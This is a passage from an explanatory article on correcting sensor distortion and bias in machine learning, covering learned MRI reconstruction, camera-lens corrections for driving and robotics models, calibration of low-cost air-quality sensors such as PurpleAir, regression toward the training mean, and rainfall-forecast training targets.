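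Some reconstruction methods with mathematical guarantees make a similar assumption, that an image is sparse, meaning that a few components describe most of it in a suitable representation. Gottschling and colleagues explain that these methods are accurate and stable if no two sparse images differ by something in or near the null space. The sparsity assumption then leaves either one candidate or several that are nearly alike.

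Iagaru and colleagues give an example in which a learned prior works until they add noise. They trained networks to restore blurred, shrunken images of handwritten digits, leaving every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. Without noise, a network restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, including the digits missing from its training. This was possible because no two images in the collection shrank to exactly the same small image, so each small image matched only one original. Networks trained and tested with noise made mistakes, and they made more as the noise increased. At the highest noise level, a network restored one 4 as a convincing 9.

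Another sensor can also rule out candidates. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) suggests reconstructing several MRI contrasts together, since scans with different settings show the same anatomy differently. It also suggests combining the outputs of several models, but this offers weaker protection because models working from the same samples lack the same information and may produce the same wrong detail. Repeated readings can help if something changes between them. For example, a camera that shifts slightly between frames samples different points of a scene, so the frames together can contain detail that no single frame does.

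Learned reconstruction can also have clinical benefits. Haller et al. (2025), in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, cite shorter waiting lists, greater comfort and less blurring from patients' movements, but warn that lesions may appear or disappear at very high acceleration. Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, reconstructed the same scans of 47 patients with two learned methods, and the one that also raised the resolution made tumours that had spread to the brain easier to detect. This is compatible with the data processing inequality, because a human reader does not extract everything a scan contains, and processing can make faint evidence easier to see.

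Priors are least reliable for unusual cases, which are often the reason for the scan. Suppose 1 scan in 1,000 contains a cyst that leaves no trace in the measurements. The measurements then can't change the probability of a cyst, so the best single reconstruction leaves it out, even for the patient who has one. A larger training set gives a more precise estimate of how common such cysts are but does not help identify which patients have one.

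A network can do worse on features absent from its training data. Gottschling and colleagues describe a network trained to reconstruct images of ellipses. When they gave it measurements of an image that also contained a bird and a logo, it washed out the new detail and distorted the ellipse directly above, even though it had trained on ellipses.

### What training can still do

A model can report what remains uncertain, for example by giving a range of 80 to 100 for a clipped reading instead of a single value. For images, some methods generate many reconstructions that fit the measurements and mark where they differ. Iagaru and colleagues caution that this works only if the generated images follow the true distribution. If the generator never produces cysts, none of its reconstructions will show one, and their consistency will make the absence of a cyst look certain.

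One proposed test checks whether the measurements support a detail that worries a radiologist. A program replaces the detail with another, such as normal tissue, using only changes in the null space, which leave the measurements unchanged. If the altered image still looks realistic, the measurements aren't enough to determine which version is true. If it doesn't, they support the original detail. The test requires an exact description of how the scanner turns a scene into measurements, and that relationship must be linear.

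Uncertainty estimates can also guide the collection of more data. In work cited by Gruber and colleagues, labelling examples where the model's uncertainty came from a lack of training data worked better than labelling examples chosen at random, while labelling examples with high irreducible uncertainty did not help. For the clipped sensor, labelling more readings of 80 would not help. Repeating the measurement through a filter that halves the signal would be more useful, since values from 80 to 100 would then read 40 to 50, well within range.

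A program can apply the same reasoning during a scan by comparing the scenes that still fit the data and choosing the next measurement to best distinguish them. With the three-pixel device, measuring the total again would give 6 for both candidates, but measuring the middle pixel alone would give 6 for one and 0 for the other.

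## How should a known distortion be built into training?

When a distorted reading still contains the information a model needs, engineers can correct for the distortion in four main ways. They can invert it before the model receives the input, train or fine-tune the model on distorted inputs, supply the sensor's calibration parameters as an extra input, or train on distortions drawn at random from a range so that one model works with many sensors.

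Engineers face this choice whenever they replace the camera on a vehicle or robot. *Automated Generation of Transformations to Mitigate Sensor Hardware Migration in ADS* (Von Stein, Wang and Elbaum, 2024) lists examples from commercial self-driving systems. Waymo moved from ordinary "pinhole" cameras to fisheye lenses and from rolling to global shutters, and Tesla moved from black-and-white to colour. A network trained on the old camera's images may steer badly with the new camera, even on the same road.

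### Inverting the distortion

To undo a lens distortion, engineers first work out its formula, usually by photographing a known pattern. For each pixel of the corrected image, software then finds the matching point in the distorted image and copies its value. The model doesn't change and needs no new labels. But the formula has to be accurate, and Gangopadhyay, Kim and colleagues (2025) warn in *Extending Foundational Monocular Depth Estimators to Fisheye Cameras with Calibration Tokens* that a minor bump, a change of focus or a new lens can make it wrong.

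Inverting the distortion also amplifies noise wherever the gain is weak. If the corners of an image receive a quarter as much light as the centre, evening out the brightness multiplies the electronic noise in the corners by four.

Correcting a fisheye image also smears its edges. A pinhole camera places a point that lies at an angle θ from the centre of view at a distance f·tan θ from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length. A common fisheye design places it at f·θ. Converting the fisheye image to a pinhole image stretches it outwards by a factor of 1/cos²θ, which is 4 at 60 degrees and about 33 at 80 degrees. Software has to fill in the extra pixels by interpolation, which causes the smearing. The converted image cannot include points at 90 degrees or more.

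Engineers usually crop the edges of fisheye images, which discards the wide view they bought the lens for. Duan, Hong and colleagues (2026) add in *Fisheye3R* that cropping reduces the overlap between successive images, and that a model needs this overlap to work out how the camera moved.

Distortion from a rolling shutter is harder to correct because the camera records an image row by row. If the camera moves while recording, upright lines lean or bend by an amount that depends on the motion, so no fixed formula will straighten them and software would have to estimate the distortion for every frame. A global shutter avoids this distortion by exposing every row at once. *Sensor Configuration Matters* (2026) compares the two shutters on four-legged robots, whose steps shake the camera. The global shutter had the lowest average error with every mapping system tested. One system, RTAB-Map, lost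 track of its position on one mission with the global shutter and on two with the rolling shutter.

### Moving a driving network to a new camera

Engineers can also train a second network to invert the distortion. PreFixer, von Stein and colleagues' version, uses pairs of images recorded by the old and new cameras side by side on one car. A small image network learns to convert each new image into its old counterpart. Training penalises differences between the converted and old images, both in pixel values and in the steering angles that the original driving network produces from them. The old camera's images and the original network's steering angles are the training targets, so nobody has to label the new images.

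Von Stein and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, with a steering network trained on 145,521 images. They made four camera changes: a fisheye lens that widened the view from 50 to 75 degrees, a shallower depth of field, a higher resolution and a lower one. The car drove ten unfamiliar 100-metre stretches of road, 25 times each. It could complete all of them with its original camera.

| Method | What it used | Average distance driven, range over the four changes |
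|---|---|---|
| Hand-made inversion | Existing image-processing tools | 84.4 to 90.0 m |
| Learned inversion (PreFixer) | 50,000 image pairs | 87.2 to 93.0 m |
| Fine-tuning | 50,000 images from the new camera | 71.8 to 82.5 m |
| Retraining on simulated images | Old images altered to resemble the new camera's | 37 to 64 m |

The learned inversion did best, but it beat the hand-made one by only about 5%, and the hand-made one needed no training on these cameras. The learned inversion also needed less data than fine-tuning. With 5,000 images instead of 50,000, the fine-tuned networks drove 17.7 metres less on average. With the learned inversion, the drop was under 5 metres for three of the changes but 24.2 metres for the fisheye lens, which distorts different parts of the image by different amounts.

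The poor result for retraining reflects the simulated images more than retraining itself. It was worst, at 37 metres, for the higher-resolution camera, whose simulated images were enlarged copies of the old ones. Enlarging an image doesn't add the detail that a sharper camera records. Von Stein and colleagues also blame the approximate simulation. They did not test a network retrained on a full-sized set of real images from the new camera, which would have been a stronger competitor.

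Training the original network took 7,596 minutes, and training a converter on 50,000 pairs took between 811 and 4,340 minutes. The steering network takes 1.4 milliseconds per image, and the converter adds about 7. This is fast enough for 15 images a second, but von Stein and colleagues caution that the converter may not suit vehicles with little processing power. They did not test the change from rolling to global shutter.

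### Training on the distorted images

With enough labelled images from the new sensor, engineers can skip the formula and let training find the best rule for those images. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can work well, but only narrowly. The study compared networks with people on 12 kinds of image distortion, using 82,880 human trials. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or bicycle. Networks trained on ordinary images did worse than people on nearly every distortion.

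Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate network on each of several distortions, and each network beat people by a large margin on its own distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts each pixel's brightness by a random amount. People find the two kinds of noise similar. Networks trained on every distortion except one type of noise still scored only 11 to 14% on the missing type, where chance was about 6% and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

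Engineers often simulate the new sensor because labelled images from it are scarce. In *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022) explain that noise added to a finished picture looks different from real sensor noise, because a camera sharpens, denoises and adjusts the colours of its raw measurements before it outputs a picture. They instead start from raw measurements and simulate the camera's processing, but they note that their method does not yet cover changes to the lens or the sensor.

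Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model, needs less data than training a new one from scratch. It can also overwrite what the model learned earlier, and it makes the model specific to the new sensor, so a vehicle with two kinds of camera may need two models. How much fine-tuning harms a model is uncertain. Gangopadhyay and colleagues used simulated fisheye images to fine-tune three large models that estimate distances from a single image, and all three became less accurate on real fisheye images. For the best of them, UniDepth, the error on indoor scenes rose from 0.279 to 0.432.

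That is weak evidence against fine-tuning in general, because the comparison used a single fixed learning rate and other settings might have worked better. Duan and colleagues had much better results with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small additions to them. LoRA cut a 3D scene reconstruction model's error in estimating camera rotation on fisheye images from 8.9 to 4.4.

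### Giving the model the calibration

Suppose a company has measured the offset of each of its thermometers. A model that receives both the reading z and the offset c can learn to compute z − c, and it will then work on thermometers not in its training data. The offsets must vary during training, because if every thermometer reads 3 degrees high, the model cannot learn from the data how the answer depends on c. The company must also update the recorded offsets as the thermometers drift.

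For a camera, the parameters describe the lens and the camera's position and angle. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (2025) uses them to calculate the line along which light reached each pixel, and gives those lines to a robot's control model along with the image. The reason given is that a model without those lines has to learn to work out the camera's position while learning the task, which takes more data.

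*RayViT* (2026) adds similar information to a large pretrained image model and reports much better robustness when a robot's camera moves. The method required no additional sensors or training images from other viewpoints. A further change to the training objective helped only once the model had the geometric information, which suggests that this information accounted for much of the improvement.

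### Training over a range of distortions

If nobody will know the calibration in use, engineers can vary the distortion at random during training, but this makes the model somewhat less accurate. In the earlier thermometer example, with a variance of 4 in the true temperatures and 1 in the noise, a model trained on one accurate thermometer had a mean squared error of 0.8. A single model might instead have to serve many thermometers whose offsets vary around zero with a variance of 1, with no input identifying the thermometer. The offsets then act as extra noise, so the fitted slope drops from 0.8 to 4/(4 + 1 + 1), or about 0.67.

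On a thermometer with no offset, the error rises slightly, from 0.8 to 0.89. On one that reads 3 degrees high, the error is 4.9, compared with 6.6 for the model trained only on the accurate thermometer. This training trades some accuracy on the usual sensor for smaller errors on unusual ones.

The trade-off can be milder for images. A single temperature reading doesn't show the thermometer's offset, but a fisheye image shows its distortion because straight edges look curved. Duan and colleagues found that a simple classifier using a network's internal features could distinguish fisheye images from ordinary ones with over 99.9% accuracy. A network with enough capacity can therefore learn a different response to each lens instead of one compromise. The networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on eight distortions did well on all eight.

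*Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) measured how training on distorted images affects accuracy on clean ones, using networks that steer from camera images. It tested nine distortions, including blur, noise, lens distortion and changes in colour. The score was the share of steering angles within a given tolerance, averaged over six tolerances from 1.5 to 75 degrees. Adding all the distorted images to the training set raised the score on such images by about 20 points and lowered it on clean images by 0.4 points. AugMix, a popular method that combines several alterations of each image, lowered the score on clean images by 5.2 points.

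Their own method repeatedly picked the severity of each distortion at which the network performed worst and trained on that. It finished by training on clean images alone, stopping if the overall score began to fall. The score rose by 23.9 points on distorted images and by 2.1 on clean ones. But on a larger set of driving images from Honda, the clean score fell by 2.6 points.

Shen and colleagues also reported a gain of 13.8 points on distortions missing from the training set, such as fog and snow. This looks more encouraging than the 2018 results, but some of the new distortions resembled those used in training. Motion blur, for example, is much like the blur in the training set.

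Variety in the training data can even improve performance on the original sensor when data are scarce. *Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning* (2026) compares robot control models trained from one camera view and from five. In one test, the single-view model succeeded 54% of the time from its own view and at most 7% from two others. The five-view model succeeded 68% of the time from the original view, and 66% and 77% from the others. The additional views gave it more examples to learn from, which here outweighed any difficulty of handling several cameras.

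### How much have large pretrained models changed?

Today's large image models were trained on far more varied pictures than the networks of 2018. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) finds that vision-language models, which answer questions about images, handle many common distortions fairly well, presumably because their training data contain many of them. Noise, blur and snow affect the models more. Size also seems to help. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025), larger transformer models were the most robust overall. Higher image resolution helped only in some areas of use.

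Other tests are less favourable. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday alteration, including JPEG compression and changes in brightness. They measured how far each alteration moved the list of numbers a model uses to represent an image, and found that the models were generally not robust. Accuracy on later tasks such as classification also fell. They propose further fine-tuning and report that it improves robustness without making the models less useful.

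Fine-tuning for another purpose can have the opposite effect. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test of 84 versions of CLIP, a widely used model that links images with text, in which fine-tuning could weaken a helpful tendency to rely on shapes. *SwordBench* (2026) tests CLIP on 19 distortions at increasing severity, and ordinary random noise noticeably reduced its accuracy from the third of five levels. The experiments left out the fifth level because it often hid the object completely, and no training could correct that.

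Unusual lenses are a clearer weakness. Gangopadhyay and colleagues studied three distance-estimating models that had been trained on between 1.4 million and 63.5 million images, mostly from ordinary cameras, and still made large errors on fisheye images. Because the models already worked well on ordinary scenes, a small addition was enough to correct them. The researchers added "calibration tokens", short lists of trainable numbers that the model processes alongside the image, and left everything else unchanged.

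Training the tokens takes four steps:

1. The original model estimates the distances in an ordinary photograph.
2. Software warps the photograph with a random fisheye distortion.
3. The model estimates the distances again from the warped version, this time with the tokens.
4. Software unwarps the second estimate, and training adjusts the tokens to bring it closer to the first.

This needs neither fisheye images nor measured distances. The tokens reduced the error on real indoor fisheye images by 12 to 17%, but outdoors they reduced UniDepth's error by only 2%. Gangopadhyay and colleagues also compared UniDepth with tokens to DepthAnyCamera, a model that uses the camera's parameters to convert images to a common format. Outdoors, UniDepth with tokens had a slightly lower average error (2.040 against 2.067), but only 66% of its estimates were close to the true distance, against 85% for DepthAnyCamera.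 Knowing the camera's calibration is therefore still useful when it is available.

Duan and colleagues applied calibration tokens to models that reconstruct whole scenes, and varied the simulated distortion widely during training. In a controlled test on one model, the tokens cut the error by 48 to 64% across seven types of fisheye distortion, even though training had used only one family of lens formulas. On a set of street scenes, one model's error in estimated camera rotation fell from 20.2 to 10.3 after training with simulated fisheye images, and to 2.4 when training also included real images from the same collection. On indoor scenes from a camera that supplied no fisheye training images, adding the real images lowered the error only from 4.9 to 4.4. Much of the improvement that real images brought on the street scenes therefore probably came from adapting to that particular camera and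 setting.

In the same study, tokens trained only on fisheye images made results worse on ordinary ones, while training on a mixture weakened the fisheye correction. Duan and colleagues avoided both problems by having the classifier identify each image's camera type and switch the tokens on only for fisheye images. Ordinary images go through the original model, and the switching adds about 6% to the running time.

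### When the bias is in a physical model

Sometimes the sensor is accurate and the bias lies in the theory used to interpret its measurements. INFORM is a physical model that uses properties such as leaf area and chlorophyll content to calculate the light a forest reflects. To estimate these properties from satellite measurements, researchers usually simulate many forests with INFORM and train a network to recover their properties from the simulated light. But INFORM simplifies real forests, so the network learns from biased examples.

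*From Spectra to Biophysical Insights* (She, Atzberger and colleagues, 2024) instead trains on real satellite measurements. One network estimates seven forest properties from the measured light, and INFORM calculates the light that a forest with those properties should reflect. A small correction network then adjusts INFORM's output, and training reduces the gap between the adjusted output and the original measurement. A single offset would not have been enough, because INFORM's infrared values were too low for deciduous forests and too high for conifers. To train through INFORM, the researchers had to rewrite 1,742 lines of its code with help from GPT-4.

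The study used 17,962 measurements from 1,283 sites in Austria. On test data, the mean squared error in reproducing the measured light was 0.6676 for the usual method and 0.0217 for the new one, about 31 times lower. Most of that improvement came from training on real measurements, which reduced the error about eightfold, to 0.0856, without the correction network. Adding the network reduced it about fourfold again.

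These figures also measure how well the system reproduces the light, not how well it estimates the forest's properties. She and her colleagues had no direct measurements of those properties, so they checked whether the estimates were plausible. Without the correction, the estimates for several properties bunched at the ends of their permitted ranges. With it, they varied smoothly over the seasons and differed between conifers and deciduous trees as expected.

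A flexible correction can still hide errors in the estimates. If the system overestimates a forest's leaf area, the correction network may be able to adjust the calculated light to match the satellite's measurement anyway. Measuring leaf area on the ground at some of the sites would show whether this had happened.

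## How well does correction against a reference instrument work, and how long does it last?

Ground measurements of leaf area would give the forest model a reference. Owners of cheap air-quality sensors get one by co-location, which means putting the sensor beside a trusted instrument for weeks or months so that both sample the same air. They then fit a formula, usually including humidity and temperature, that uses the sensor's readings to estimate what the trusted instrument would read. Afterward, they move the sensor to where it is needed, or leave it in place and take the trusted instrument away.

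### One formula for a whole country

The PurpleAir is a popular outdoor sensor that costs about 250 dollars. It shines a laser through the air and uses the scattered light to estimate the mass of PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across. Barkjohn, Gantt and Clements (2021), in *Development and application of a United States-wide correction for PM2.5 data*, describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) corrects it. They collected about 12,000 daily averages from 50 sensors standing beside official monitors in 16 states. In most of the country the sensors read about 40% too high. The correction is

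PM2.5 = 0.524 × reading − 0.0862 × humidity + 5.75

with PM2.5 in micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³) and humidity in percent. For a reading of 40 at 60% humidity, this gives 20.96 − 5.17 + 5.75, or about 21.5. At 30% humidity the same reading becomes 24.1, because the sensors overestimate more in damp air.

The formula reduced the root mean square error (RMSE) from 8 to 3 µg/m³, when the average concentration was 9 µg/m³. To test the formula in new places, Barkjohn and colleagues refitted it without each state in turn and applied it to that state. The corrected readings fell in the right category of the official air quality index 91% of the time. Formulas with more terms, including one with 15 coefficients besides the constant, fitted the full dataset slightly better but did no better on the left-out states.

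One formula can correct thousands of PurpleAir sensors only because they agree closely with one another. Each unit contains two laser sensors, and the researchers discarded days when the two differed by more than 5 µg/m³ and also by more than 61%.

The PurpleAir's electronics warm its case, so the humidity sensor inside reads 10 to 24 percentage points drier than the outside air. This does little harm because the researchers fitted the formula to the same dry readings. Using humidity from a weather station instead would make the result less accurate, since an increase of 15 points would lower it by 1.3 µg/m³.

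Errors caused by dust are harder to correct. Large particles scatter less light for their mass, so the sensor reads low on dusty days. Barkjohn and colleagues suspect that dust caused some large underestimates in California, and they doubt that the PurpleAir's own data are enough to correct them. The type of particle is a hidden condition, like the sunshine that the thermometer's log left out.

### Do learned corrections do better?

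A neural network can fit more complicated errors than a linear formula can, including delayed effects of weather. In *A temporal deep learning framework for calibration of low-cost air quality sensors*, Sengupta, Bush and colleagues (2026) trained an LSTM, a network that processes measurements in sequence, on data from one sensor beside an official station in Oxford. Earlier processing had already removed slow drift from the readings.

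On held-out test data, the corrected readings closely matched the reference instrument. R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average, was 0.97 for PM2.5, 0.91 for the coarser PM10 and 0.88 for nitrogen dioxide. On a separate week at the end of the records, it fell to 0.75, 0.71 and 0.63. R² can fall because pollution varies less in a single week, but the average errors also grew by 68 to 91%. One week is too short to show whether the sensor had drifted or the conditions were unusual.

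The corrected data still met the European Union's accuracy requirements for this kind of monitoring. The uncertainty for nitrogen dioxide was 22%, against a limit of 25%, and the uncertainty for particles was well below the limit of 50%. But Sengupta and colleagues reached these figures after further adjusting the slope and intercept, which the rules allow. This adjustment also needs reference data, so the result doesn't show that the network could meet the requirements on its own.

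### Moving a corrected sensor

Even simple corrections fitted in one place often fail in another. Barkjohn and colleagues tried two local PurpleAir formulas on their national data. One from Oregon, which an agency had fitted to winter wood smoke, gave results 34% too low on average, and one from Salt Lake City gave results 51% too high.

A flexible model can fail much more badly. Yin, Gersey and Zhang (2025), in *In-field Calibration of Low-Cost Sensors through XGBoost & Aggregate Sensor Data*, trained a correction on 34 sensors in Antwerp using XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Its RMSE was 5.2 on test data from Antwerp and 250.7 in Oslo. These scores add up the errors of many sensors, so they don't describe a typical one. The inputs included longitude and latitude, and a tree trained only on Antwerp has no useful thresholds for separating places in Norway. A linear version of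 the model scored 33.4 in Oslo.

Brief further training reduced the error on the new network to 6.5. Yin and colleagues also added two new sensors to a network the model already covered. The error rose to as much as 24.9, then fell to 6.4 after similar retraining. This retraining is quick but still requires reference measurements for the new sensors.

Engineers can also estimate a sensor's correction from reference stations elsewhere, giving nearby stations more weight. *Geographically Weighted Regression for Air Quality Low-Cost Sensor Calibration* (2025) tested this on five sensors. The two that did worst were in surroundings very different from those of the nearest stations. Each produced more than 100 negative concentrations, which are physically impossible, among about 1,300 measurements. The other three produced between 21 and 85. Distance alone is therefore not enough to predict whether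 a correction will transfer.

### Six months in one laboratory

Yun, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tested several of these problems together in *Low-Cost Sensor Calibration for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring*. From January to July 2026, they ran pairs of sensors at five spots in a university laboratory in South Korea, including one near a window and one near the entrance. Each pair had a cheaper sensor and a more expensive one that served as the reference. The sensors measured carbon dioxide, carbon monoxide, temperature, humidity and PM1 (particles less than 1 micrometre across).

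They then compared eight models, including a small neural network of their own, in a standard test and four harder ones:

- In the standard test, each location had its own reference during training.
- In the test with few references, the models trained on cheap readings from all five locations but reference readings from only one.
- In the test on an unseen location, the models trained at one location and then corrected sensors at the other four.
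- In the drift test, the models trained on the first half of the records, and the researchers tracked the error over the last 40%.
- In the test of sudden events, the researchers measured the error around the opening and closing of windows or the door.

The table gives the results for the paper's own network, which had the lowest or second-lowest error in every case. The first four rows show RMSE, and the last shows how much the error grew between the first and last quarters of the drift test.

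| Test | Carbon dioxide (ppm) | Carbon monoxide (ppm) | PM1 (µg/m³) | Temperature (°C) | Humidity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference at every location | 8.65 | 4.80 | 8.34 | 2.11 | 4.89 |
| Reference at one location | 8.45 | 4.69 | 8.74 | 4.30 | 6.78 |
| Unseen location | 9.68 | 7.56 | 8.85 | 4.51 | 8.21 |
| Window or door events | 15.5 to 17.6 | not tested | not tested | 5.6 to 5.8 | not tested |
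| Growth in error over time | 37% | 25% | 57% | 32% | 31% |

When only one location had a reference, the error for both gases stayed about the same, but the temperature error doubled. Leaving the other locations out of training made little further difference to the PM1 error but raised the carbon monoxide error by 61%. Even within one room, then, sharing a reference works for some quantities but not others.

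Around sudden events, the network's carbon dioxide errors were about twice as large as in the standard test, and its temperature errors were more than two and a half times as large. Yun and colleagues recorded the state of the door and windows only every half hour, so these figures cover periods around the events rather than the exact moments of change. The network did not receive these records as input, so it had to infer the changes from the readings.

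In the drift test, every model's error grew for every quantity, by between 25% and 109%, over a test period of little more than two months. Yun and colleagues conclude that a fixed correction cannot eliminate long-term drift and that sensors need periodic recalibration or continuing adaptation. However, the models were trained mainly on data from winter and early spring and tested on data from late spring and early summer, so some of the added error may come from warmer, more humid air instead of ageing sensors. Repeating the test over a second year would help separate the two causes.

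The reference devices are also inexpensive. Yun and colleagues classed sensors as low-cost or reference by market price, and even the more expensive ones are small electronic modules. The temperature reference is a DHT22, a common hobbyist part. The particle reference is a PMS7003, made by Plantower, which also makes the laser sensor inside the PurpleAir. The errors in the table therefore measure disagreement with a somewhat better sensor, which may itself be biased or drifting.

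The paper does not report the errors before correction, but its average readings set a minimum for them, because an RMSE can't be smaller than the average difference between two sensors. For carbon dioxide, that difference was about 26 ppm across the five locations, so the corrected error of 8.65 is a clear improvement. For temperature, the average difference was only about 1.5 degrees. The uncorrected error could therefore have been larger or smaller than the corrected error of 2.1, so we can't tell from these figures whether correcting the temperature helped.

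### The pull towards the training average

Even with a perfect reference and no drift, a correction fitted by least squares has a bias that depends on its training data. Noise flattens the fitted slope by the factor λ, as the thermometer example showed. For readings with no offset and a gain of 1, this gives

average corrected value = m + λ(x − m)

where x is the true value and m is the average true value in training. With λ = 0.8 and a training average of 10, a true value of 20 comes out at 18 on average, and a true value of 5 comes out at 6.

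This happens even though the correction minimises the mean squared error. When the corrected value is 18, the true value averages 18, but when the true value is 20, the corrected value also averages 18. If the legal limit for a pollutant were 19, a typical day at 20 would appear to be within it. Low true values come out too high on average, and the errors cancel over the whole dataset, so an average error of zero will not reveal them.

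*Bias and Priors in Machine Learning Calibrations for High Energy Physics* (Gambhir, Nachman and Thaler, 2022) shows why this matters in particle physics. Physicists train corrections on simulated collisions, where they know the true values, and may then use them to search for undiscovered particles. A useful correction has to work for those particles too, even if they are much heavier than anything common in the training data.

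Their test used jets, the narrow sprays of particles that collisions produce. A neural network learned to correct the combined mass of two jets in simulated ordinary collisions, where large masses are rare. For these collisions, the detector's values were about 5% too low before correction and nearly right on average afterwards. But when the researchers reweighted the simulated data to imitate a new heavy particle, the same network gave clearly biased masses. The mix of true masses had changed, but the detector's response to any given true mass had not.

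The simplest of the three remedies they discuss is to train on a wide, even range of true values. In the example above, where λ = 0.8, the standard deviation of the true values is twice that of the noise. If it were ten times that of the noise, λ would be 100/101 and a true value of 20 would come out at 19.9. For an air sensor, though, this requires both very clean and very polluted days while the reference is present, and the weather may not produce them.

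Another remedy is numerical inversion, in which the engineer fits an equation that predicts the reading from the true value, then solves it for the true value. The fit describes only how the sensor responds to each true value, so how common that value was in training no longer matters. Barkjohn and colleagues fitted the PurpleAir formula this way, with the official measurement as the input, so it largely avoids the pull if the official measurements contain little noise. Numerical inversion becomes difficult with many inputs, which is when neural networks are most useful.

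Gambhir and colleagues favour a third approach, maximum likelihood, which picks the true value that would make the observed reading most probable. They trained a network to do this and report that it corrected both ordinary collisions and the imitation heavy particle without bias. The method can still be biased for some kinds of noise. For example, if a reading is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the true value, the method picks the reading itself, which on average is half the true value.

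Removing the pull raises the mean squared error, as it does with the thermometer. A regulator checking the worst days, or a physicist measuring an unfamiliar particle, has good reason to accept the larger error.

All three remedies work only if the sensor responds to a given true value the same way in use as in training, and only within the range of the training data. Physicists have a further problem when their simulation of the detector is wrong and they adjust it to match real measurements. In 2022 Gambhir and colleagues knew of no way to make this adjustment that didn't depend on the mix of true values, and they left the problem open.

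### Readings outside the training range

Wildfires took the PurpleAir formula well beyond the data behind it. The highest daily average in the original dataset was 109 µg/m³, and fewer than 4% of days exceeded 20. In thick smoke the relationship between reading and concentration bends, so Barkjohn, Holder and colleagues (2022), in *Correction and Accuracy of PurpleAir PM2.5 Measurements for Extreme Wildfire Smoke*, fitted a curve for very high readings:

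PM2.5 = 0.000421 × reading² + 0.392 × reading + 3.44

For a reading of 1,000 at 50% humidity, the original formula gives 525 µg/m³ and the new curve gives 816. The researchers use the original formula up to a reading of about 570, then blend it into the new curve over the next 40 units. With this extension, the average bias was close to zero for concentrations between 400 and 600 µg/m³ and −7% above 600. Individual measurements remained uncertain, with an RMSE of 216 in the highest range. No test on the original dataset could have revealed the need for the new curve, because the data from each left-out state fell within roughly the same range as the rest.

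A country-wide dataset can also have gaps. In *Calibration of PurpleAir low-cost particulate matter sensors*, Mathieu-Campbell, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out that the EPA's data included few sites in the humid southeastern United States, and developed a separate model for high humidity. The EPA's original results had hinted at this problem, since adding humidity to the formula reduced the RMSE in every region except the southeast, where it rose slightly.

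### When the reference is wrong

A correction reproduces the errors of its reference, as did the model whose labels came from an equally faulty thermometer. Even official instruments give different readings. The EPA's dataset combined measurements from filters, which technicians weigh, and from automatic monitors. In the official comparisons available, ten of the automatic monitors read more than 10% higher than the filter method, and some read up to 30% higher.

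Barkjohn and colleagues fitted the formula to each kind of reference separately. The multiplier on the PurpleAir reading was 0.492 with the filters and 0.537 with the automatic monitors, a difference of about 9%. Excluding the model of monitor that read highest hardly changed the multiplier, so that model does not explain the difference. They used both kinds of data because they judged the difference small enough and because filters alone would have given them far fewer measurements. Official checks suggested that most agencies' filter results were themselves between 1 and 22% too low.

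Weather forecasting has a larger version of this problem. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. This model cannot represent individual rain showers, so it approximates their effects. As a result, ERA5 has too much drizzle and too little heavy rain, and the AI models learn to reproduce both errors.

In *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model*, Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues (2026) retrained AIFS, the AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, replacing its rainfall targets with data from IMERG, a NASA product that combines measurements from many satellites. They call the retrained model Laxmi. They kept the network's design and most of the other weather data the same, so most of the change in the rainfall forecasts probably comes from the new targets.

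Laxmi reduced the overprediction of drizzle, meaning less than 3 millimetres a day, by 33%. It produced days with more than 50 millimetres of rain 68% as often as IMERG recorded them, compared with about 30% for the original AIFS. A standard score for probability forecasts improved by 19% one day ahead but by only 3.4% ten days ahead. Laxmi gave the best forecast of where total rainfall would exceed 150 millimetres for seven of ten tropical storms that reached India. The European centre's physical model was best for two and the original AIFS for one.

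The heaviest rain remained a weakness. Laxmi never produced more than 300 millimetres in a day, while the physical model did so about a tenth as often as IMERG recorded such amounts. For storm totals above 250 millimetres, each model gave the best forecast for five of the ten storms.

IMERG also has biases, which Schmitt and colleagues attribute to the way it converts satellite signals into rainfall and to its own calibration. Its microwave measurements are unusable over frozen surfaces, so the researchers limited their global tests to latitudes between 60°S and 60°N. More importantly, they scored the forecasts against IMERG itself. If IMERG records too much rain somewhere, Laxmi will have learned to forecast too much there, and this will score as an improvement over the original AIFS.

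Independent evidence supports IMERG as the better reference. It consistently ranked as the leading global satellite product in earlier comparisons with ground radar and rain gauge networks, and studies using gauge data have found that ERA5 produces rain too often and too lightly. Much of Laxmi's improvement is therefore probably real, but the percentages measure only agreement with IMERG. Ground networks are more accurate but miss much of the tropics, so a global model can't be trained on them. Schmitt and colleagues suggest using them to fine-tune regional versions. Testing Laxmi against gauges used in neither its training nor IMERG's calibration would show how much of the 19% improvement remains.

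## Can a system calibrate its sensors without a reference?

Scientists can check a satellite's rainfall record against rain gauges, but much of the tropics has few gauges, and many networks of cheap sensors have no trusted instrument nearby. Operators can still compare the sensors with one another, or with a model's prediction of what each should read. These comparisons show how the sensors differ, but finding the true value takes a further assumption, and any error in that assumption can make the result wrong.

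### What agreement cannot show

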